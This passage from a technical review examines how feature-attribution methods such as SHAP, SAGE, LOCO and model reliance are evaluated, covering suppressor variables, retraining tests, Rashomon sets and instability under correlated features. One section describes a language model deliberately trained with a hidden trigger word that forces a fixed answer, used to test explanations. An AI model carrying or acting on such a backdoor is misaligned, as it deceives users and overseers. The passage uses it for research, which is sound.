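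A benchmark that uses one kind of explanation as its reference will penalize methods designed to produce the other. Camburu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which kind they are aiming for, and point out that users learn more from both than from either alone. Both can be calculated from the interaction coefficients, which for the first review are 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and −0.6 for the pair. Adding half of the −0.6 to each word's coefficient gives the Shapley values, and adding up the coefficients within each set of words shows which sets reach 0.7.

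### Suppressor variables: features that cancel noise

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare scores with the model or with the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, x₁ = s + d, and a second sensor records only the noise, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The second sensor carries no information about the signal, yet *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that its weight is as large in magnitude as the first sensor's. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

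In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Haufe and co-authors tested popular explanation methods on generated data with a known linear structure. They defined a feature as important if it is statistically dependent on the target. Many of the methods did poorly by this standard because they gave importance to suppressors, which help a model predict the target but are not statistically dependent on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that the scores of several methods for neural networks reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. Those methods will therefore give importance to any suppressor that a linear model uses.

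What the Shapley value gives a suppressor depends on the value function. Let s and d be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the loss be squared error. The two-sensor model then has these global scores:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, marginal removal | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | 0 |

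The zero in the last row appears to meet Wilming and Haufe's standard only because two opposite effects cancel in the average. With marginal removal, x₂ makes the predictions worse by 1 when it is added first and better by 1 when it is added after x₁.

A nonzero importance score for x₂ is a correct measure of reliance in both usual senses: the output falls by 1 if x₂ rises by 1, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5 if we train a new model without x₂. The error comes only from reading the score as a claim about the world, such as that the second sensor detects the signal. That misreading can be serious, since a medical researcher could mistake a suppressor for a sign of disease.

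Coefficients on sets make the misreading less likely. With conditional removal and accuracy as the value, the coefficients are 0.5 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.5 for the pair, so x₂ is useful only in combination with x₁. Context weights let the user choose between the two questions. Putting all the weight on the empty context gives x₂ a score of zero, which agrees with Wilming and Haufe's definition. Putting it all on the full context gives x₂ a score of 0.5, which is the drop in accuracy when the second sensor is lost.

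Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, also used the data as their reference. They tested SAGE and Shapley effects. Shapley effects apply the Shapley value to the variance of the model's output. They took four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew, drew 100 resampled versions of each, and checked whether the top-ranked features were the relevant ones.

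The results depended heavily on the amount of data. With boosted trees and 100 cases in the smaller class per feature, both methods rarely, if ever, found all six relevant features. With 200 cases per feature, both found them most of the time, while mean absolute SHAP values still rarely did. Logistic regression needed far less data. No method was consistently right at 5 cases per feature, but both did fairly well at 18, though a search for the best subset did better.

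The average AUC with boosted trees was 1.0 in both settings, so near-perfect prediction did not guarantee that the scores identified the right features. But a mismatch could mean either that the scores misdescribed the model or that the model relied on features not used to generate the outcome, and the design cannot distinguish between the two.

### Planted triggers and irrelevant sentences

To test explanations of a language model, Lee and colleagues trained one to answer with a single fixed character whenever the prompt contained a particular rare word, the trigger. An explanation of that answer should point to the trigger. They made two versions, and both gave the fixed answer every time the trigger appeared.

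| Method | Share of credit on the trigger, mild training | Share of credit on the trigger, aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 100% |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 6% | 67% |
| Kernel SHAP | 1% | 14% |

The aggressively trained version had lost most of its other abilities. It solved 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model. The low figures for the milder version are hard to interpret. The researchers know how it responds to complete prompts, but these methods also run it on prompts with words missing, where other words may still affect the probability of the fixed answer.

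A similar problem arose with image classifiers trained to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% of the credit on the shape in a convolutional network. When the background helped to predict the shape, the shape's share fell to 53%, as it should if the network had learned to use the background. In a vision transformer, another type of image model, the shape received only 68% of the credit even with balanced backgrounds. The transformer learned its rule from data, so the method may have misplaced the credit or the model may really have used the background.

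In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested their method, FeatureSHAP, on prompts containing text that should get no credit. FeatureSHAP splits a prompt into meaningful segments and estimates a Shapley value for each, based on how similar the output stays when segments are missing. The researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, into requests to write or summarize code, and kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed exactly the same.

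On average the planted sentence received 1% to 5% of the credit, depending on the model and task, compared with 16% to 19% when scores were random. Its share was about as low when the planted text came from another programming prompt and so looked more relevant.

This test is fairly easy to pass. Vitale and colleagues also had a separate language model guess the scores from each prompt and output, without running the model it was supposed to explain, and it gave the planted programming text 1% to 3% of the credit. FeatureSHAP's typical score for that text was lower in most comparisons, but a low score for obviously irrelevant text is weak evidence that the remaining credit is in the right place.

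The filter keeps only cases where the planted text has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. That text could still change the output when other segments are missing, and a small Shapley value would then be correct, even if the test counts it as a mistake. The filter can also leave few cases. With GPT-4.1-nano and text from other prompts, 54 remained from a benchmark of 1,140 code-writing tasks.

### Edited sentence pairs

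Researchers can use pairs of sentences that differ in one word to test explanations of a model's internal features as well as its inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifier.

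They then made 100 minimal pairs, either by deleting the only word that expressed a sentiment or by adding a short clause of the form "it was [word]" to a neutral sentence. They tested whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUC was 0.792 for inserted words but only 0.520 for removed ones, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-2's output did reflect most of the edits. The probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

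Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and conclude that the scores reveal the presence of an influence better than its absence. A simpler reason may be that the scores appear to describe the edited sentence, where a feature that the deletion has switched off has little to contribute. A method can also raise its AUROC by finding features whose activity changed, whether or not they affected the output. A more direct check compared the scores with the effect on GPT-2 of switching off each feature. The correlation was 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions.

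The study also compared global scores for 116 features with the effect of artificially raising each feature's activity. The size of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network), but the sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that averaging destroys information about direction.

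For the linear classifier, this result follows from the definition of the global score as an average of signed SHAP values, which largely cancel in a linear model. The remainder depends on the difference in a feature's mean activity between two samples of the same collection of reviews, and the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The coefficients did indicate direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The experiment therefore leaves open how well mean absolute SHAP values would do.

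The study's comparison is also mismatched, because SHAP explained the classifier while the researchers measured effects in GPT-2. They did this deliberately, but a classifier can use information that GPT-2 carries without using, and a correct explanation of the classifier would then look wrong.

### Removing the top-ranked features

Deletion and insertion tests don't require knowing the rule the model follows. If a ranking is good, removing the top few features, or adding them to an empty input as AUP does, should cause most of the change in the model's output.

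The weakness of deletion tests is that they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Camburu and colleagues give an example with a rule that rates the smell of a beer by attaching each opinion word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the rule takes the rating from "peculiar". If we delete "Tastes", the word "horrible" attaches to the smell instead and the rating drops sharply. Because of such incomplete sentences, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". Deletion tests and Shapley values can both have this problem, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

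In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a remedy. The researcher removes the top-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information. But it is a different model from the original. With the duplicate features discussed earlier, removing one copy would not reduce its accuracy, even if the original model used only that copy.

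Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, applied this design to boosted trees that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The model uses 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's past accuracy. They compared rankings by mean absolute SHAP value, by permutation importance and by split gain, which measures how much a feature improves the fit when the trees split on it. On the larger of two datasets, with 2.6 million answers, the full model had an AUC of 0.777. After retraining, a lower AUC means that the ranking had picked out features that were harder to replace:

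| Features removed | SHAP | Permutation | Split gain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.647 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.688 |

SHAP beat random removal at every step on both datasets, but the simpler rankings did about as well. Padi and colleagues conclude that the test supports any reasonable ranking, not Shapley values in particular, which seems right.

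Their results for groups of features show that retraining can rank groups differently from SHAP. On the smaller dataset, the mean absolute SHAP values of four features about a student's past answers add up to 0.864, and those of two difficulty features to 0.563. Yet retraining without the four lowered the AUC by 0.036, and without the two by 0.041. Part of the mismatch may come from adding up absolute values, which can overstate a group's importance. The rankings can also differ because SHAP measures how much the original model uses the features, while retraining measures how much of their information the other features cannot replace.

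The experiment also exposed duplicate rows in an earlier version of the smaller dataset, which leaked the correct answer into a feature meant to record recent accuracy. That feature ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.384. As the researchers removed more top-ranked features, the AUC at first rose instead of falling, from 0.805 after one removal to 0.817 after two. After they rebuilt the dataset, the feature's score fell to 0.213 and it ranked fifth. The original SHAP score probably described the model accurately, because the model had learned to rely on the leak.

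### Testing scores for sets of features

Nearly all of these experiments test scores for single features or for segments treated as single features. Scores for learned sets have had fewer tests, and one of the most recent is in *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026). Its method explains one image at a time. It starts from an important pixel and uses second derivatives of the model's output to find other pixels whose effect depends on it. It collects up to a few thousand of these into a set, favouring pixels from the same part of the image, and repeats this to obtain five sets. *H-Sets* describes the scores in terms of Harsanyi dividends, but its formula adds up values for random subsets of each set without subtracting the effects of smaller subsets, so a score also includes what the pixels do individually.

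The evaluation of H-Sets used ROAD, a variant of the deletion test that fills in removed pixels with estimates based on their neighbours, plus some noise. This avoids both blank patches and retraining. Across four image classifiers and two datasets, H-Sets did better than integrated gradients, which scores single pixels, in all eight comparisons. The margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.31 on general photographs and from 0.02 to 0.05 on photographs of birds.

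This is weak evidence that sets are better than single features, because H-Sets uses integrated gradients to choose its starting pixels. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose the starting pixels at random, the method did worse than integrated gradients on three of the four bird classifiers, scoring 0.49 against 0.61 on one of them. ROAD may also favour compact regions, since neighbouring pixels reveal more about a single missing pixel than about the middle of a large hole.

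The H-Sets paper also includes a test with a known shortcut, using a dataset of handwritten digits in which a small patch in each image is correlated with the class, so that a classifier learns to use the patch. H-Sets highlighted the patch as well as it should have in the example images. This is the right kind of test, but the paper reports no error rate or comparison with a single-feature method.

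No study appears to compare learned weights on feature sets with a model's known reliance over a whole dataset. WeightedSHAP, Sum-of-Parts and H-Sets have mainly been tested on individual predictions. A global test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take handwritten models like those in XAI-Units, include ANDs, ORs and duplicate features, and calculate how much each feature changes the output and how much accuracy falls without it. They could then test how well people can work out those two quantities from the set weights, and whether single-feature scores would work just as well.

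## Comparisons across models and datasets: correlated features, equally accurate models and averages

Retraining a model on the same data can produce an equally accurate model with a different ranking of the features. Both rankings may be correct, because each describes its own model. To interpret a global score, a reader needs to know which model it describes and which population of cases it averages over. Someone who wants to learn about the data rather than one model also needs to know what the accurate models have in common.

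### Model reliance and its range over good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the permutation test, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases, into a ratio called model reliance:

model reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / original loss

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues then consider every model in a chosen class, such as all linear models, with a loss at most slightly above a reference model's. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

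The range can be very wide when two features are perfectly correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is their shared value plus random noise with variance 1. Any linear model whose two weights add to 1 then makes the same predictions on real data, with a squared error of 1. Shuffling a feature adds twice the square of its weight to the error.

| Model | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on both, shuffled together |
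|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 9 | 3 | 3 |

If the class allows only weights between 0 and 1, the range for each feature runs from 1 to 3. If it allows weights of any size, the range has no upper limit. Model class reliance therefore depends on the analyst's choice of class as well as on the data.

Separate ranges for x₁ and x₂ also hide a trade-off, since no accurate model has a reliance of 1 on both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows this trade-off by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. With weights between 0 and 1, the points in this example form a curve from (3, 1) through (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 3). *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also covers all the models in a Rashomon set, and addresses the instability of earlier measures of this kind, which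 can change substantially when the data change a little.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among cases that match on all the others. It measures the information that only this feature provides, such as what a person's wealth adds to a prediction of promotion once their age is known. For the duplicates it is always 1, because cases that match on x₂ have the same x₁. Exact matches are rare with many features or continuous measurements, so this version is harder to estimate.

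### Reliance on race and sex in COMPAS

The range can also help when nobody outside a company can inspect its model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues obtained its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted flexible models to predict those scores, rather than actual reoffending, from five variables. They counted a model as good if its loss was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

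| Variables shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex did not raise the loss of any good model in the class by more than 56%, and every good model relied substantially on age, priors and the felony charge. Both findings cover all the good models in the class, so a score for one model could not have established either.

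These limits apply to COMPAS itself only if the class contains a good model that relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses those variables directly or through proxies missing from the dataset. Nobody can check that assumption from these data. The low figures for race and sex aren't enough to tell whether COMPAS is fair, because the number of priors can act as a proxy for race. The upper limit of 3.61 comes from a restriction on how complex the models could be, so COMPAS may rely on age and priors more heavily than that.

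### The impossibility theorem for correlated features

If the order of two features' importance differs between accurate models, no single ranking can match all of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem about three properties of a ranking.

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
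- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of efficiency.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking then puts j above k for every model, including the one that gives k the higher score. But a ranking faithful to that model must put k above j, so no ranking can have all three properties. Caraker and his co-authors checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof does not use the Shapley formula, so it also applies to scores with learned context weights.

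The result depends mostly on the assumption, which the paper justifies by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping the same two inputs of a model produces an equally accurate model with the two features' scores exchanged. This argument requires the features to be interchangeable, which correlation alone does not guarantee. The paper's headline claim that no ranking can have the three properties "when features are collinear" is therefore too broad.

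The paper's numerical predictions are also less secure than the theorem, because they depend on extra axioms about how boosted trees choose their splits. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that a model will split on one of the two features 5.3 times as often as on the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Caraker and colleagues describe two ways to live with the theorem. An analyst can explain a single model, which gives a faithful and complete ranking that may change after retraining. Or the analyst can train many models and average their mean absolute SHAP values, a method they call DASH. This gives up completeness, because features with the same role have the same expected average and should be reported as tied. In practice the averages of a limited number of models rarely come out exactly equal, so the analyst also needs a statistical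 test to decide which differences to treat as ties. (Listing the features alphabetically would be stable and complete too, but it would disagree with half the models about any two interchangeable features.)

### How often rankings change in practice

The main experiment used 30 measurements of breast tumours and 50 boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds. Two of the measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. The flip rate for their order was 48%, and the maximum is 50%. The flip rate was 2% for another pair, which had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly differed in importance.

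Some of this instability came from the test data, because each seed also changed the split between training and test cases. With the split held fixed, the share of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 37% to 23%. Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 87% of pairs above 10%. Recalculating the SHAP scores for one fixed network put only 11% of pairs above 10%, so sampling error in the estimates was not the main cause of the networks' instability.

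Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of the datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if even one correlated pair of features had a flip rate above 10%, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones, partly because larger datasets have more pairs to check. In data on 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations from 0.50 to 0.86, but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

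Averaging over models lowers the flip rate, but sometimes slowly. In one simulation, the rate was 16% to 19% for single models and 3% to 4% for averages of 25. For the tumour perimeter and area, averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero for averages of 50, but this is probably an artefact, since only 50 models existed and every average of 50 would have been the same. The paper's formula suggests that about 120 models are needed to reduce the rate to 5%.

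Unstable rankings can matter to individuals. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated types of income, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 models. Caraker and his co-authors also conclude that a SHAP-based audit for discrimination through proxies can be as arbitrary as a coin flip. This is a fair warning about claims about a whole training procedure, but an auditor who examines the model a lender actually uses can reproduce its scores, and the existence of other models does not make those scores wrong.

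### Scoring correlated features as one group

In the example with duplicates, every model in the table has a reliance of 3 on x₁ and x₂ when they are shuffled together. Scoring the two features as a group therefore avoids the conflict, even though their individual scores differ between models. Two groups of about equal importance can still swap ranks from one model to another, and the theorem then applies to the groups.

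The analyst has to score the group as a unit, because the sum of the members' absolute scores can differ between models that make identical predictions. The models x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ make identical predictions here, but with marginal removal the features' mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 and 0 for the first and 1.60 and 0.80 for the second. The sums are therefore 0.80 and 2.40. When the pair is treated as a single player, it gets 0.80 in both models.

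The drawback is that the group's score doesn't show which member a particular model uses. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total and describing its members as interchangeable. That description is accurate for the data, but it can be wrong for a model in use. If x₁ and x₂ are two sensors and the model uses only the first, only a fault in the first ruins the predictions. Dividing the group's score equally would be stable, but it would give the unused sensor half the credit.

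Conditional removal has much the same effect as an equal split. The four models produce the same output on all real data, so they have the same conditional value function, and each sensor gets a SHAP score of half the output. When the correlation is high but not perfect, accurate models can differ slightly on real data. Caraker and his co-authors prove that their theorem then applies to conditional SHAP scores too, provided the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure.

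### How correlation changes Shapley and leave-one-out scores

Some scores describe the best possible predictor instead of a particular trained model. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares two of them. LOCO ("leave out covariates") is the increase in squared error when the best predictor without a feature replaces the best predictor with all features. The paper's Shapley value averages this increase over all feature sets.

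They use a linear model to show how correlation affects both scores. The table below applies their argument to five features with variance 1 and gives the scores of x₁. Decorrelated LOCO is the LOCO score x₁ would have if it were independent of the other features and its relation to the outcome stayed the same, divided by the variance of x₁.

| Outcome, apart from noise | Relation among the features | LOCO | Shapley value | Decorrelated LOCO |
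|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | independent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2x₁ | all identical | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ | all identical | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

(For the last case the paper prints a larger Shapley value, which appears to be the total for all the features instead of the share of x₁.)

Verdinelli and Wasserman call these effects correlation distortion. If we want to know how strongly the outcome depends on x₁ itself, the Shapley value is too low in the second row and too high in the fourth. This contradicts earlier suggestions that the Shapley value solves the problem of correlated features, since it only spreads the credit among them.

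Scores that correct for correlation can be difficult or impossible to estimate. When all the features are identical, no amount of data can distinguish 2x₁ from 2x₂, so the decorrelated score of 4 is defined but nobody can estimate it. With weaker correlations, estimating the score requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely occur in the data. In one simulation, a second feature was roughly three times the square of the first, and the estimated score was much too low because the model had to extrapolate to regions with no data.

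Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend the simpler correction of dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. Suppose x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the only other feature, x₂. Its LOCO score is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the part of its variance that x₂ cannot predict is also 0.19, so the corrected score is 1, the square of its coefficient. The correction is exact for linear models, reduces the distortion in many others, and fails when the features are identical, because it then divides zero by zero.

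They also suggest changing the context weights in the Shapley value to favor contexts whose features predict the outcome well and have little correlation with the feature being scored. In two simulations, the resulting scores were closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO scores were, at every level of correlation. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, but it is a good example of calculating context weights from data for a stated purpose. WeightedSHAP, by contrast, chooses weights that help a few features reproduce a prediction.

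They also propose plotting the LOCO score of a growing group of features. The analyst starts with one feature and adds others one at a time, beginning with the one most correlated with it. If the score starts near zero and rises sharply when a strongly correlated feature is added, this suggests that the first feature looked unimportant only because the other could replace it.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, object that the effect of correlation is not always a distortion. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area give much of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each measurement adds should prefer a score that discounts this overlap, but someone looking for useful predictors may not. This seems right, and it explains why the zero in the second row of the table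 is correct for someone deciding whether to keep paying for x₁.

### What an average over cases hides

Even for one model with uncorrelated features, a global average can hide large effects that are rare. Suppose a model of medical risk adds 100 points for an allergy that one patient in a thousand has, and moves the risk one point up or down depending on the patient's sex. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.2 for the allergy and 1 for sex. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the allergy, the allergy's mean absolute value would be 50. The model is the same in both places, so a global score has no definite meaning until we know the population.

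In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) compared the mean absolute value with other ways of summarizing SHAP scores. They used a model that predicts income from US census data (the Adult dataset) and one that predicts the risk of death from health surveys (NHANES). Age ranked first in both models by mean absolute value. This is unsurprising, but it does not show whether age matters equally for everyone or whether the models rely on other features for some groups of people.

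One alternative is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. In the allergy example, it is 100 for the allergy and 2 for sex, which reverses the ranking. The range is useful for finding unusual cases and errors in a model, but a single unusual row in the data can determine it. Okeson and colleagues found that different summaries led to substantively different conclusions about the two models, and they suggest using several side by side.

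All ten developers in the preliminary interviews used rankings by mean absolute value in their work, even though some knew the drawbacks. In the main study, seven people saw the usual ranking first and then rankings by four different statistics. They became less certain that they understood the model, which was probably an improvement. However, they worried about how long the comparison would take.

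Averaging also happens inside each local Shapley value, before anyone combines the cases. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies models that use different features in different regions of the data. In a small example, a model returns x₁ when a switch is off and x₃ when it is on. The switch is off half the time, x₁ and x₃ have mean zero, and all three inputs are independent. When the switch is off and x₁ and x₃ are both 1, the model returns 1 and ignores x₃, but the Shapley values are 0.75 for x₁, 0.25 for x₃ and 0 for the switch.

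The feature x₃ gets credit because the switch is unknown in some contexts, so the value function includes cases where it is on. The switch gets zero because its effects cancel. Learning that it is off raises the expected output by 0.5 if we know only x₁ and lowers it by 0.5 if we know only x₃. Amoukou and Brunel object that x₃ is irrelevant to the case. As with the earlier examples of irrelevant features, this objection is reasonable for a local explanation but not for a global one.

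Their alternative, R-LOCO, falls between a local and a global explanation. It trains models with and without each feature and records how much worse each case's prediction is without it. It then groups cases with similar increases in error and reports the average for each group. For the switch model, a good grouping would separate the cases where the prediction depends on x₁ from those where it depends on x₃, whereas a global bar chart would give the two features equal bars. The scores describe newly trained models, so they are not evidence of what an existing model uses. Like LOCO scores, they can be near zero for both of two duplicate features.

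### From a model to conclusions about the data

Researchers often explain a model to learn about something outside it, such as disease or income. More test cases do not make that inference reliable. In the duplicate example, with a million rows, the mean absolute SHAP values of the model x₁ would have very narrow confidence intervals around 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The model x₂ would have equally narrow intervals around 0 and 0.80. These intervals would measure uncertainty about each model's scores, but not about which model a team happens to train.

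Intervals for scores that describe the population, such as LOCO, have to allow for errors in the fitted models as well. Verdinelli and Wasserman fit models on one part of the data and calculate the scores on another. The usual formula for an interval fails when the true score is close to zero, which is where an analyst needs it to decide whether to drop a feature. They therefore widen every interval by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows, and admit that this is ad hoc. Estimating Shapley values in this setting also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets to sample has to grow in proportion to the number of cases, and each set may need a new model.

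A range over good models can protect against some errors in the choice of model, but not all. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with curved relationships and fitted only linear models. When the curvature was moderate, intervals based on model class reliance contained the true reliance at the intended rate, while ordinary intervals began to fail. With stronger curvature both failed, even though the model class reliance intervals were two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

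Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend the use of trained models as stand-ins for the data. They argue that a model which predicts well should mainly use features that provide information the others do not. Their experiments with boosted trees, random forests and neural networks support this. They require a score to be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing about the outcome once the others are known. SAGE with conditional removal fails this requirement because it also gives nonzero scores to features that are merely correlated with a useful one. But their argument excludes features that are exact functions of others, and accurate models are most likely to disagree about near-duplicates. Caraker and colleagues found flip rates of 28% to 48% for four pairs of tumour measurements whose order earlier studies had presented as stable.

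Agreement among good models is better evidence than any one model's score. In the duplicate example, the lowest reliance among good models is 1 for each feature separately and 3 for the pair. The data therefore support the claim that the outcome is related to whatever x₁ and x₂ both measure, but not that either feature is indispensable.

A causal conclusion requires further assumptions. Fisher and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor's reliance on a yes/no treatment can be written as a formula that includes the size of the treatment's average effect and how much the effect varies between patients. The predictor can therefore rely heavily on a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, even when the average effect is zero. The result holds only if the recorded patient characteristics account for all confounding and every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either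 option.
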